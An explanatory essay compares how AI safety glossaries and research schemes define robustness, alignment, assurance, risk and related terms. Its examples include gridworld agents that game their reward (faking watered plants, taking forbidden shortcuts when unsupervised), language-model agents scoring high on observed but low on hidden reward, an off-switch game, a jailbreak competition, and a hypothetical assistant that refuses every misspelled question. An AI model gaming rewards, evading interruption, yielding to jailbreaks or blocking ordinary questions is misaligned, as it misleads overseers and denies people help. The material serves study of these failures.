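# How AI safety glossaries define robustness, alignment and assurance, and how they relate present harms to long-term risk

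## What AI safety glossaries are and the basic terms they use

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Its vocabulary comes from several older fields, including safety engineering (the analysis of hazards in aircraft, nuclear plants and cars), computer security, machine learning and law. The same word can have different meanings in different fields, so reports on AI safety often include a glossary, a list of terms with short definitions. Most of these glossaries include at least one of the terms robustness (roughly, holding up under bad conditions), alignment (doing or aiming at what people intend) and assurance (work that gives grounds for confidence in a system), but their definitions sometimes differ.

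### Who writes the glossaries

The longest glossary considered here, with well over a hundred entries, is in the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments started this series of scientific reports after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the second report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many kinds of task, and makes no policy recommendations. The glossary supports the report's stated aim of building a shared understanding among policymakers.

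A much shorter list, of sixteen terms (hereafter "the Singapore glossary"), comes from a consensus document on research priorities. The document grew out of scientific meetings in Singapore in April 2025 and May 2026. Its contributors, from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society, published the current version in July 2026.

Governments write glossaries to make their rules compatible. The Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, which European and American officials published in 2023, covers 65 terms. The officials hoped that more similar definitions would give firms more legal certainty and lower the cost of complying with two sets of rules. Many entries come from standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),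 whose definitions engineers and auditors already use.

Trade associations write glossaries for their members. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published *Key terms for AI governance* in 2023. It has updated the glossary several times with advice from specialists, and the list now has 99 terms. The AI Alliance's *Glossary of Terms* is a working list for an industry group that builds software for testing AI systems. University centres also explain the vocabulary of new laws to outsiders, as Georgetown University's CSET has done for the European Union's code of practice on AI.

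### Recording a meaning, fixing one, and making one law

Some definitions report how people use a word, as a dictionary does, and these reports can be right or wrong. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) does this where it reprints official definitions of "AI model" and "AI system" side by side.

More often, a glossary defines its terms for a single document. The Singapore contributors note under their table that "Different authors have used a variety of non-equivalent definitions", and that their own entries show how they use the terms, "not how they should be used in general". The AI Alliance likewise separates industry-standard terms from those that are merely "useful for our purposes". A definition of this kind cannot be false, although it can be inconvenient or its writers can use it inconsistently. A reader who applies it to someone else's report is responsible for the mistake.

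Definitions in a statute have legal force. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines terms "For the purposes of this Regulation", and those definitions determine who owes which duties. For example, whether a piece of software counts as a "safety component" helps determine whether it is high-risk under the Act and therefore subject to additional obligations. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the term. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Software that serves only convenience, user assistance or quality control, with no bearing on safety, is excluded unless its failure would endanger somebody. Some products may therefore have left the high-risk category when the amendment took effect, even though their software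 had not changed.

Firms adopt standards voluntarily, but EU law can presume that a firm following a recognised standard has met the matching legal requirement, which gives the standard's wording legal weight.

The EU-US terminology mixes all of this in one table. Two columns give the EU and US definitions, where the officials had them, and another gives a joint one. The officials did not expect the joint version to replace the others. They wrote that their list "does not aim at achieving complete harmonisation" of EU and US usage, since differences in regulation and culture may call for different definitions. They also set aside 41 terms as "pending", mostly because legislators were still working on them. These include "artificial intelligence", "harm" and "risk", so the terminology was published without agreed definitions of these terms, although it was meant for a risk-based approach to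 AI.

### Specification, verification and validation

An imaginary hospital assistant will help to test the definitions in this and later sections. It is a program that answers patients' questions about their medicines. A patient types that she has missed her morning tablet, or asks whether she may drink wine with it, and the assistant replies in ordinary language. An outside company supplies the underlying large language model, which has learned from huge amounts of text. The hospital adds a chat window, the patient's list of prescriptions and its own medicine leaflets. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* reprints a passage in which EU lawmakers say that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system. By that definition, the company's model became part of an AI system when the hospital added the chat window and the other components.

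A **specification** is a definite statement of what a system should do; the Singapore glossary has "Specific definition of desired system behaviour". For the assistant it might have three rules:

- answer only from the hospital's leaflets;
- never tell a patient to change a dose;
- send anyone who reports chest pain to emergency staff.

People in the field also use the word for the problem of getting such a statement right, which is harder than it looks.

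**Verification** means giving evidence or proof that the system meets its specification. Engineers phrase this as "did I build the system right?" The hospital could put 5,000 old patient questions to the assistant and count the answers that break a rule. A programmer could prove from the code that a very simple rule always holds, such as showing the emergency number under every reply. The Singapore wording, "justifications or guarantees", covers both methods. The Trade and Technology Council asks for evidence that the system meets "all performance requirements" in its specification. This is hard to meet for a language model, because no finite set of test questions covers everything a patient might type. Testing can support the claim that the assistant never advises a change of dose, but cannot establish it.

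**Validation** means checking whether the developers built the right system. Suppose the assistant passes every test, but pharmacists then learn that half of patients' questions are about painkillers and herbal remedies bought without a prescription, which the leaflets do not mention. The assistant declines to answer these questions, as its specification requires, so it passes verification but fails validation.

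That verdict depends on whose definition the hospital applies. In the Singapore glossary, validation checks both the specification and the finished system against the needs of "the user, developer, or society". The EU-US officials defined it as confirming, with objective evidence, that "the particular requirements for a specific intended use" are fulfilled. Under that wording, a hospital that had written down "questions about prescribed medicines" as the intended use could call its assistant valid even though its patients would leave without an answer. The Singapore definition is more useful for AI safety because it allows validation to show that the requirements themselves were wrong.

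Other documents also use "validation" in conflicting ways. In the EU-US table, the American source for "model validation" describes it as activities "intended to verify that models are performing as expected", which is close to what other sources call verification. The officials chose an ISO definition for their joint entry instead. They also listed plain "validation" as a pending term while defining it in the main table. The EU AI Act uses "validation data" as machine-learning engineers do, to mean data for evaluating a trained system and tuning its settings, partly to keep it from memorizing its training examples. An engineer who reports that the hospital's model did well in validation may mean only that it did well on such data, which does not show whether it meets patients' needs.

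### Hazard and risk

Bengio and colleagues' glossary has no entries for specification, verification or validation, but it defines hazard and risk, which the Singapore glossary leaves out. This difference reflects two traditions, one that starts from what a system should do and another that starts from what could go wrong.

A **hazard** is "Any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm". Suppose the assistant tells a patient on the blood thinner warfarin that she can safely take ibuprofen. The two together can cause serious bleeding, so the answer is a hazard even if she never acts on it. **Risk** combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Bengio and colleagues, in a scientific report, and the EU's lawmakers, in a statute, define it in nearly the same words.

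The AI Alliance, which adapts its entry from NIST, attaches the probability to an event instead of to the harm, which changes the numbers people quote. If the assistant gives 10,000 answers a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous, it gives ten dangerous answers. If one patient in ten follows the advice and comes to harm, the hospital sees one injury a month. The probability of the event is then one in 1,000 per answer, and the probability of the harm is one in 10,000. A careful analyst reaches the same total either way, because the AI Alliance's "consequences" account for the patients who ignore the advice. But someone who compares a probability from one report with a figure from another can be wrong by a factor of ten.

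These definitions also don't specify how to combine likelihood with severity. The common method is to multiply them, which gives an expected amount of harm. This treats one death as equal to some number of upset stomachs, and the hospital has to choose that number itself.

### One phrase with incompatible meanings: "systemic risk"

Writers on AI agree on what "risk" means but now use "systemic risk" in different senses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) traces the phrase to the Bank for International Settlements, where it meant a disruption of financial services that was caused by damage to the financial system and could seriously hurt the wider economy.

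Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that arise from the way AI changes human behaviour, organisations or social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to, for example, public health, safety or fundamental rights. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of firms that build on the models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the law presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The EU definition therefore requires a direct link to capabilities, which Bengio and colleagues' definition rules out. They point out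 this conflict in a note to their glossary entry. The 2026 amendments did not resolve it, since the wording of the EU definition still matches the earlier text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models. According to CSET, companies under the code must always assess four "specified" systemic risks and must also look for others.

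| Risk | Category in Bengio and colleagues | Specified systemic risk in the EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons (the code adds radiological and nuclear ones) | Malicious use | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Yes |
| Manipulation | Malicious use | Yes |
| Loss of control over AI systems | Malfunctions | Yes |
| Effects on the labour market | Systemic risks | No |
| Loss of human autonomy | Systemic risks | No |

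No item is systemic in both columns. The EU list is open-ended, so a company could add a labour-market shock if it traced the shock to what its model can do. But two officials who agree that "systemic risks deserve priority" may mean entirely different risks.

The code's short list was a compromise. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the negotiators disagreed over whether to define the term mainly around extreme dangers to society or to give equal weight to others, such as violations of fundamental rights. The code acknowledges fundamental rights in general terms, but the four risks it specifies are largely traditional AI safety concerns.

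At the hospital, people would look for "systemic risk" in different places depending on which definition they used. If nurses stop checking interactions because the assistant usually gets them right, Bengio and colleagues would call that a systemic risk, and an old, weak model could cause it. The EU definition focuses on the company that supplies the model and on what the model could do, no matter who uses it.

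### A call for a standard taxonomy

Some practitioners think reducing this kind of confusion is worth money and effort. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a field-wide agenda based on interviews, a workshop with 14 participants and difficulty ratings from seven more experts. "Clarify language through a standard taxonomy" ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness, a score that weighs importance against the effort needed and the work already under way, but it did not make the top ten for importance alone.

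"AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from hackers, or it can mean the consequences of advanced AI for national security. "Alignment" can refer to one user's wishes or to the values of a whole society. Gekker and colleagues argue that without common terms, funders, researchers and policymakers work in separate groups and miss chances to cooperate, and that public debate gets worse. They expect that even partial agreement would help and would require modest resources. Several of them disclose that they work for firms that sell AI security services, though they do not name the taxonomy among the recommendations that match those firms' business. Their case is weaker because they do not measure the harm this confusion causes, though the surveys of usage and tests of comprehension they propose would begin to do so.

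Their main proposal is a "living glossary", open to revision, that would list rival definitions together and explain the context of each. They warn against standardising too early, because some disputes over words are disputes over substance, which a tidier definition would hide. The dispute over "systemic risk" is partly about wording and partly about substance. Officials could remove much of the confusion by adding a word or two to the phrase, but a glossary cannot settle whether threats to fundamental rights deserve the same attention as weapons and loss of control.

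## How AI safety is divided into specification, robustness, assurance and alignment

Before these terms appeared in glossaries, researchers used most of them as headings when dividing AI safety into research problems. They drew up several such schemes between 2016 and 2024, and did not arrange the terms the same way in each.

### Accidents and where they start

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) contains an early list of problems that later schemes draw on. Public debate at the time often concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Amodei, Olah and colleagues thought such scenarios led to needless speculation and preferred problems that researchers could already study in experiments. The list covers only accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design, so it excludes deliberate misuse.

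Their classification depends on where in the design process the mistake happened. It uses the idea of an objective function, the mathematical score that training pushes a system to improve. An imaginary office-cleaning robot illustrates the five problems, which fall into three groups:

- **The designer chose the wrong objective.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean (a negative side effect). Or it earns reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision (reward hacking).
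- **The right objective is too expensive to check often.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a phone that somebody dropped, and it cannot ask the staff about every object (scalable oversight).
- **The objective is right, but the learning goes wrong.** The robot tries out mopping methods and puts a wet mop into an electrical socket (unsafe exploration). Or it learns to clean in an office and then works dangerously in a factory (distribution shift).

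Amodei and colleagues consider an objective wrong if it leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". More training would make the robot with the bad reward better at not seeing mess, but the office robot would benefit from more training in factories. This resembles the later distinction between specification and robustness, though in 2016 "robustness" was only part of one problem's name, and neither alignment nor assurance was a heading.

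### A test with two reward functions

A year later, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the contrast into a formal test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The team, who worked mainly at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, built small games on grids of at most ten by ten cells. In each game, a program called an agent moves one cell at a time. It learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions, receiving numerical rewards and adjusting its behaviour to collect more of them.

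Every game has two functions, each of which gives a number for any action in any situation:

- the **reward function**, R, which the agent observes and learns from;
- the **performance function**, R∗, which measures what the designers actually want and which the agent never sees.

The game poses a robustness problem if R and R∗ are identical, and a specification problem if they differ, because R then leaves out part of what the designers want.

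In one game, a box blocks the direct route to a goal. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step. The direct route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent cannot get it out again, while a longer route leaves the box movable. R ignores the box. R∗ subtracts 10 points if the box is in a corner and 5 if it is against a wall. Suppose the direct route takes five steps and the longer one seven:

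| Route | Reward R | Penalty for the box | Performance R∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (5 steps) | 50 − 5 = 45 | 10 | 35 |
| Longer (7 steps) | 50 − 7 = 43 | 0 | 43 |

An agent that maximises R takes the direct route, which earns it two more points of reward but scores eight points worse on what the designers wanted. Better training doesn't help, because 45 is the highest score available on R.

In another game, R and R∗ are the same, so the goal is stated correctly. The agent learns to cross a bridge over a lake of lava, and the designers then move the bridge by one cell. Leike and colleagues tested A2C and Rainbow, two learning algorithms that were recent at the time. After a million training steps, A2C averaged −78.5 points on the changed map and Rainbow −72.5, so both did badly even by the reward they had learned from. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same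 wall until the game ended.

Both algorithms earned high rewards but low performance scores in the box game and three other specification games. Their agents took a forbidden shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. In a boat race, they went back and forth over one tile, which earned as much reward as completing the course. In a garden, they put a bucket over their heads, which made every tomato plant look watered. Leike and colleagues had expected this because neither algorithm had a way to handle a faulty reward.

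*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies the same two scores to agents built on language models. In the box game, one agent averaged 32.32 points on the observed reward and 22.82 on the hidden one. If the 2017 penalties still applied, that 9.5-point gap means the agent left the box in a corner in at least nine games out of ten.

The same experiments include a game with an off switch, where the gap was reversed, with the agent scoring −1.64 on the observed reward and 41.27 on the hidden one. In the 2017 version of this game, one tile on the way to the goal freezes the agent half the time, and the agent can press a button to disable that tile. The designers want it not to press the button, so R∗ counts only the games in which it did not freeze. The 2026 scores are consistent with an agent that didn't press the button and received less reward as a result. A gap between R and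 R∗ therefore shows what kind of problem the game poses, but judging whether the agent behaved well requires looking at its score on R∗.

### What the test can and cannot classify

The test depends on what designers write into R∗, and designers can disagree. In one of the 2017 games, the agent can drink a flask of whisky worth 5 points on its way to a gold coin worth 50. Drinking makes most of its moves random, so it struggles to reach the gold. Leike and colleagues counted the 5 points in both functions, which made this a robustness problem. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a version that leaves the 5 points out of R∗. The two functions now differ, so under the formal test the game poses a specification problem, although it is still labelled a robustness problem. The drink does the same damage in both versions, but the classification changed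 because the designers of the later version did not think the drink was worth anything.

Leike and colleagues accept that outside a game, R∗ exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for. Suppose the hospital assistant from the previous section tells a patient to double her dose. Its engineers can see that the answer is wrong, but to classify the failure they must also know what the training rewarded. If patients' ratings had rewarded such confident advice, the specification was at fault. If the training had penalised every change of dose and the assistant still recommended one when asked an unusual question, it lacked robustness.

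Leike and colleagues also suggest that safety research should prioritize specification problems. An agent usually collects more reward as it becomes more robust, so it has an incentive to overcome robustness problems but none to correct a faulty reward function. This argument is sound as long as the agent is still learning under the conditions that cause the problem. The lava agents had finished training when the bridge moved, so the incentive came too late to help them. A system can overcome robustness problems this way only where failure is tolerable and the system can learn from it, and many dangerous uses of AI don't meet those conditions.

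### Assurance as a third category

Even when a system is well specified and robust, people have to find that out before they rely on it. In September 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind published a division of AI safety that added assurance to specification and robustness. *Safe Machine Learning*, a 2019 workshop at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, adopted these three categories. Its organisers described specification as "defining the purpose of the system", robustness as designing it "to withstand perturbations", and assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling its activity before and during operation.

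The workshop sorted topics by the kind of work they require, which moved some of them to different categories. Leike and colleagues had classed interruptibility (whether people can safely stop an agent) as a specification problem, because an agent that disables its off switch is following an incomplete reward. The workshop put it under assurance, because an off switch is a means of control. Both choices are reasonable. The workshop's decision to put verification under robustness is harder to defend, because verification in the engineering sense checks a system against its whole specification, which may include much more than robustness. The workshop put fairness under specification, because old prejudices in the training data can give a system the wrong target.

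In 2021 CSET used the same three categories in a series of briefs for policymakers. There the purpose of specification is to ensure that a system's behaviour "aligns with the system designer's intentions", so alignment came in as a verb inside the definition of another term. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, the brief on specification, distinguish three levels, with the example of a robot that has to move a mug:

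- the **ideal specification** is what the designer wants (the mug arrives in time and nothing breaks);
- the **design specification** is the formula that the designer writes (penalties for slowness, for a wrong location and for coming too close to other objects);
- the **revealed specification** is what the robot does in practice.

In the gridworlds, R∗ is the ideal specification and R is the design specification. Leike and colleagues call a problem a specification problem when the two differ. Rudner and Toner use "specification" more broadly, to mean making the revealed specification match the ideal one. A robot can fail to achieve this match even when R is correct. Taken literally, their definition would count the lava agents' failures as specification problems, though they also accept that some failures are unrelated to specification.

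The categories changed again in 2022, when CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* mapped the scientific literature. CSET credited the DeepMind post for its breakdown but searched for papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Interpretability research tries to explain how a model works internally, and Rudner and Toner had presented it as a means to assurance. Reward learning is one way to teach a system what people want. These narrower topics are easier to find in a database, and CSET states that they do not cover all of AI safety. A count of assurance research based on the map would miss most work on monitoring and off switches.

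### Alignment as one problem among four

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, made alignment a category by name. ("ML" is machine learning.) They borrowed from safety engineering and described three of their four problems in terms of hazards:

- **Robustness** is withstanding hazards, such as attacks and very rare events.
- **Monitoring** is identifying hazards, for example by detecting misuse or hidden functions in a model.
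- **Alignment** is steering systems, so that they "represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values".
- **Systemic safety** is reducing hazards in how people deploy and handle AI, for example by using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks.

Hendrycks and colleagues drop specification as a heading. Their alignment category overlaps with much of it but has a broader aim, since human values include more than the intentions of one designer. Monitoring covers part of what DeepMind's researchers had called assurance, along with less obvious topics such as honesty, which they include because people can supervise a model more easily if its statements reflect what it has worked out. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this idea of safety is broader than the one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* because it includes monitoring and systemic effects.

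### Alignment or assurance as the frame

*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of the field, treats alignment as the overall category and divides it in two ways. One division is by objective and lists four characteristics an aligned system should have: robustness, interpretability, controllability (people can direct it and intervene) and ethicality (it respects social and moral norms).

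The other division is by type of work, which Ji and colleagues arrange in a cycle. "Forward alignment" trains the system through learning from feedback and learning under distribution shift, which aims to carry good behaviour in training over to new conditions. "Backward alignment" consists of assurance, which assesses how well aligned the trained system is, and governance, which covers the rules for building and using it. The results of backward alignment change the requirements for the next round of training.

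Three of these four areas are close to DeepMind's triad. Learning from feedback, like specification, is a way to convey what people want, learning under distribution shift is part of robustness, and assurance keeps its name. Ji and colleagues added governance and called all four areas alignment. They still treat AI safety as broader than alignment, since they discuss malicious use and races between developers as safety problems on the boundary of alignment. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts this scheme with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who treat robustness and monitoring as separate from alignment.

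The Singapore glossary gives the broadest role to assurance, which it defines as the process of determining whether a system performs as intended. Providing assurance "requires appropriate specification, validation, design, implementation and verification". These activities are prerequisites for assurance rather than parts of it, so a team that writes a specification is not yet providing assurance.

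| Scheme | Robustness | Alignment | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | In the name of one of five problems | No heading | No heading |
| Leike and colleagues, 2017 | One of two categories | No heading; specification is closest | No heading |
| DeepMind's triad, 2018 | One of three categories | No heading; specification is closest | One of three categories |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | One of four problems | One of four problems | No heading; monitoring is closest |
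| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | An objective of alignment | The whole | An area of alignment work |
| Singapore contributors, 2026 | A topic within system design | A separate glossary entry | Depends on specification, validation, design, implementation and verification |

### What changes with a term's place

Part of this disagreement is only apparent, because "alignment" can mean either a property of a system or a field of research. Robustness is a property of a system, and assurance is work that people do. Ji and colleagues use both meanings of "alignment", so they can count robustness among the properties of an aligned system and assurance among the areas of alignment research.

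Calling a system aligned still means different things under the two schemes. Suppose the hospital assistant answers ordinary questions as everyone intends, but gives dangerous advice when somebody pastes in a text designed to make it fail. If robustness and alignment are separate categories, the hospital can call the assistant aligned and report a robustness problem. If robustness is part of alignment, the assistant is not fully aligned. A rule that only aligned systems may advise patients would permit the assistant under the first scheme but could forbid it under the second.

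The choice of scheme also affects how much work counts as alignment. In a laboratory with ten safety researchers, four might study adversarial inputs, three audit finished models and three teach models human values. Only the last three work on alignment according to Hendrycks and colleagues, while all ten do according to Ji and colleagues. Comparing two laboratories' spending on alignment therefore means little unless both use the same scheme. The broad definition makes it harder for a company to call a fragile system aligned, but it also makes "more alignment research" a vague request, because almost any safety work would satisfy it.

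The difference mainly affects who is responsible for assurance. If assurance is a category alongside specification, a company can assign it to a separate team that checks the finished system against whatever specification the team receives. Under the Singapore definition, a company cannot separate the two this way. The hospital assistant failed validation over questions about painkillers, so auditors could not give assurance for it until somebody corrected the specification, however carefully they tested it.

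## Robustness: stable performance or safe behaviour

Every scheme in the previous section includes robustness in some form, and all are probably compatible with the idea that a robust system stays reliable under bad conditions. The definitions differ on what must stay reliable. In machine learning and engineering standards it is usually performance, so a robust system keeps doing its task well. In recent reports on general-purpose AI it is safe or intended behaviour, so a robust system does not start causing harm, even if it becomes less useful.

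Bad conditions come in two main kinds. **Distribution shift** is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a hospital assistant trained on questions about adult patients faces distribution shift when parents start asking about children's doses. An **adversarial input** is an input designed to make the system fail. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robustness in the EU AI Act, uses "natural robustness" for resistance to distribution shift and "adversarial robustness" for resistance to adversarial inputs. A system can have one kind of robustness without the other, because an adversary looks for the system's weak points, whereas a change in the patients is not aimed at them.

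### Three measures of performance

Machine-learning researchers score each answer with a **loss**, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. In the simplest version, a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1. The loss on a question x is written L(f(x), y), where f is the model and y is the right answer. All the figures for the hospital assistant in this section are invented.

**Average loss** is the mean over questions from the usual distribution, P:

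E<sub>P</sub> [ L(f(x), y) ]

The symbol E<sub>P</sub> means "the average over P". If the hospital tests the assistant on 1,000 cleanly typed questions and it gets 60 wrong, the average loss is 0.06 and the accuracy is 94%. This performance under normal conditions is the baseline for any claim about robustness.

**Worst-case loss over small changes** starts with a set of permitted changes to each question, S(x). The tester finds the version of the question with the highest loss, and then averages these highest losses over all questions:

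E<sub>P</sub> [ max<sub>x′ in S(x)</sub> L(f(x′), y) ]

For images, researchers often allow any change that alters each pixel by at most a tiny amount. For text, they need a different rule. The hospital writes ten misspelled versions of each question and counts the question as wrong if the assistant fails on the original or any of the ten. By this count, the assistant gets 390 questions wrong, so the worst-case loss is 0.39 and the worst-case accuracy is 61%.

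The assistant got 12% of the misspelled versions wrong, or 1,200 out of 10,000. The worst-case loss could have been anywhere from 0.12, if those errors had all fallen on the same 120 questions, to 1, if they had spread over every question. The average over misspellings therefore barely constrains the worst case. A patient who mistypes at random gets a wrong answer 12% of the time, but someone who can choose the misspelling can get one on 39% of questions.

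The permitted changes must also leave the right answer the same. Changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" adds only one character, but a good assistant should then answer differently. The robustness guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, discusses a system that sorts true complaints from false ones. It proposes testing the system on copies of complaints in which 5% of the words have been changed at random. A random change can remove a "not", so someone has to check that each copy's label is still correct. The guide also warns that such tests cover only inputs close to the examples tested.

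**Worst-case loss over shifted distributions** applies the average first and the maximum afterwards. The tester lists the distributions that the system might meet, U, works out the average loss on each and reports the largest:

max<sub>Q in U</sub> E<sub>Q</sub> [ L(f(x), y) ]

Suppose the assistant's loss is 0.06 on clean questions, 0.12 on misspelled ones and 0.15 on parents' questions about children. The worst-case loss is then 0.15. If 90% of questions are clean, 8% are misspelled and 2% are from parents, the average loss is about 0.067, which doesn't show how badly the assistant serves parents.

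Both formulas give the worst case only within a set that somebody chose. Enlarging that set can raise the worst-case loss but never lower it.

### The engineering standards

Engineers defined robustness before machine learning became common. A 2010 vocabulary standard from ISO and the electrical engineering bodies IEC and IEEE defines it as the degree to which a system can "function correctly in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* (2025), an entry in an online guide to systems engineering, repeats this wording. The definition specifies the conditions, but loosely.

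AI standards replaced those conditions with a much broader phrase. Part 1 of *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (TR 24029-1; ISO/IEC, 2021) defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". According to a note, the document mainly covers changes in input data, but the definition is broad so as not to exclude hardware failure. The draft of Part 3 that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment takes its terms from ISO/IEC 22989, the general vocabulary standard for AI, and uses the same definition.

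ISO/IEC 25059, a software quality standard, uses "functional correctness" where the others use "performance". arc42, a software architecture project that collects such definitions, explains that "performance" usually means speed to software engineers, whereas in AI it means how well a system does its task. Few people outside the industry can compare the original standards because, as Tamponi and colleagues point out, copyright restricts access to them. They suggest that this is one reason researchers rely on their own definitions.

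The 2025 ISO/IEC draft turns the definition into a test. An organisation measures how far performance drops between expected and unexpected conditions, then compares the drop with a threshold it set beforehand. The hospital assistant's accuracy falls from 94% on clean questions to 88% on misspelled ones, a drop of 6 points. With a threshold of 10 points, the assistant would be robust against misspelling. It would not be robust against someone who deliberately picks the most damaging misspelling, because its worst-case accuracy is 33 points below the baseline.

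A drop in performance is easy to misread without the starting score. An assistant that scores 60% on clean questions and 58% on misspelled ones has a smaller drop than the hospital's, but it scores lower on both kinds of question. A program that replied "ask a pharmacist" to everything would score 0% under all conditions, so its score would never drop. The draft treats robustness as building on an existing level of performance, but a buyer who sees only the drop could still choose the worse product.

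The draft also lets an organisation specify how a system's output should respond to changed input. The organisation may require **stability**, meaning that the output stays the same, or **sensitivity**, meaning that the output changes only within limits. AESIA's guide gives the example of an AI-controlled insulin pump, which should vary the dose but never exceed the manufacturer's limits. Those limits exist to protect the patient, so a performance test can also test safety if the organisation chooses limits that protect people.

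### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but doesn't define robustness. The European Commission's *Article 15* page says these systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The fourth paragraph, given at greater length on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15* page, adds that they must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that may occur in the system or its surroundings, particularly when it interacts with people or other systems. The article doesn't quantify "appropriate" or "as possible", but its second paragraph requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement.

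In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) read these provisions as requiring "resilience against performance disruptions". On this reading, which the Act's use of the word "consistently" supports, robustness means stable performance, as it does in the engineering standards.

Recital 75, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, instead treats robustness as safe behaviour. As AESIA quotes it, high-risk systems should be resilient "in relation to harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour", for example through mechanisms that let a system "safely interrupt its operation" when something is wrong. A system that interrupts its operation stops performing, so the aim here is to prevent harm rather than maintain service. A recital guides interpretation but does not create duties. Still, "an appropriate level" of robustness is vague enough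 that a court or regulator could read it as requiring either stable performance or safe behaviour, so a company that designs for only one is taking a legal risk.

### Why chatbots changed the meaning

Two documents from 2026 define robustness by behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) defines it as "behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances", which includes withstanding malicious users trying to make the system act harmfully. The Singapore consensus document (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls systems robust if they "continue to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances". The documents appeared five months apart, and Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and sat on the steering committee of the second. Even closely connected groups of experts have therefore not settled on whether robustness means behaving safely or behaving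 as intended.

Chatbot failures help explain why both definitions leave out performance. When someone alters a picture so that an image classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the classifier's accuracy falls. But a chatbot can fail without giving a wrong answer. If a user talks it into explaining how to commit a crime, which is called a **jailbreak**, the explanation may be accurate, clear and complete. A more capable chatbot would do more damage. Counting correct answers would miss this failure, so testers count harmful answers instead. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues use this kind of case to illustrate their definition.

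The older formulas can accommodate such cases. The tester only has to decide that the right answer, y, to a request for help with a crime is a refusal, and a chatbot that complies then has a loss of 1. The maximum and the average work as before. Much of the disagreement between the two families is therefore about what the loss should count. (Whether a jailbreak shows a lack of robustness or of alignment is a separate question, for a later section.)

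Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite a 2025 competition, reported by Zou and colleagues, in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safety guardrails of 19 systems already in use. This is strong evidence that none of today's safeguards works in every circumstance, but the total is a poor measure of how often safeguards fail, because it depends on how many people tried and how hard. A strict worst-case score would not help to rank the 19 systems either, since a system fails on a request if a single attempt succeeds. The consensus document also reports, citing the UK's AI Security Institute, that developers have greatly increased the effort needed to break their safeguards. That effort is probably the more useful measure, because it can show progress even while every system remains breakable.

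Both kinds of failure are more serious in agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats "Safety and Robustness" as a single topic and notes that a manipulated chatbot may produce misleading text, whereas a manipulated agent can run unauthorised code or leak data. Small errors also accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and can't be corrected, it completes a 50-step task without error about 61% of the time. If bad conditions reduce its accuracy per step to 98%, that figure falls to about 36%. A threshold that suits a chatbot may therefore be far too lenient for an agent.

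### The hospital assistant in two versions

Suppose the hospital builds a second, cautious version of its assistant that refuses any question containing a word it does not recognise. This version answers clean questions exactly as the original does and refuses every misspelled one. The hospital now counts harmful answers as well as correct ones. The rest are refusals or harmless mistakes.

| Result | Clean questions | Misspelled questions | Worst of the eleven versions |
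|---|---|---|---|
| Original version, correct | 94% | 88% | 61% |
| Original version, harmful | 1% | 3% | 12% |
| Cautious version, correct | 94% | 0% | 0% |
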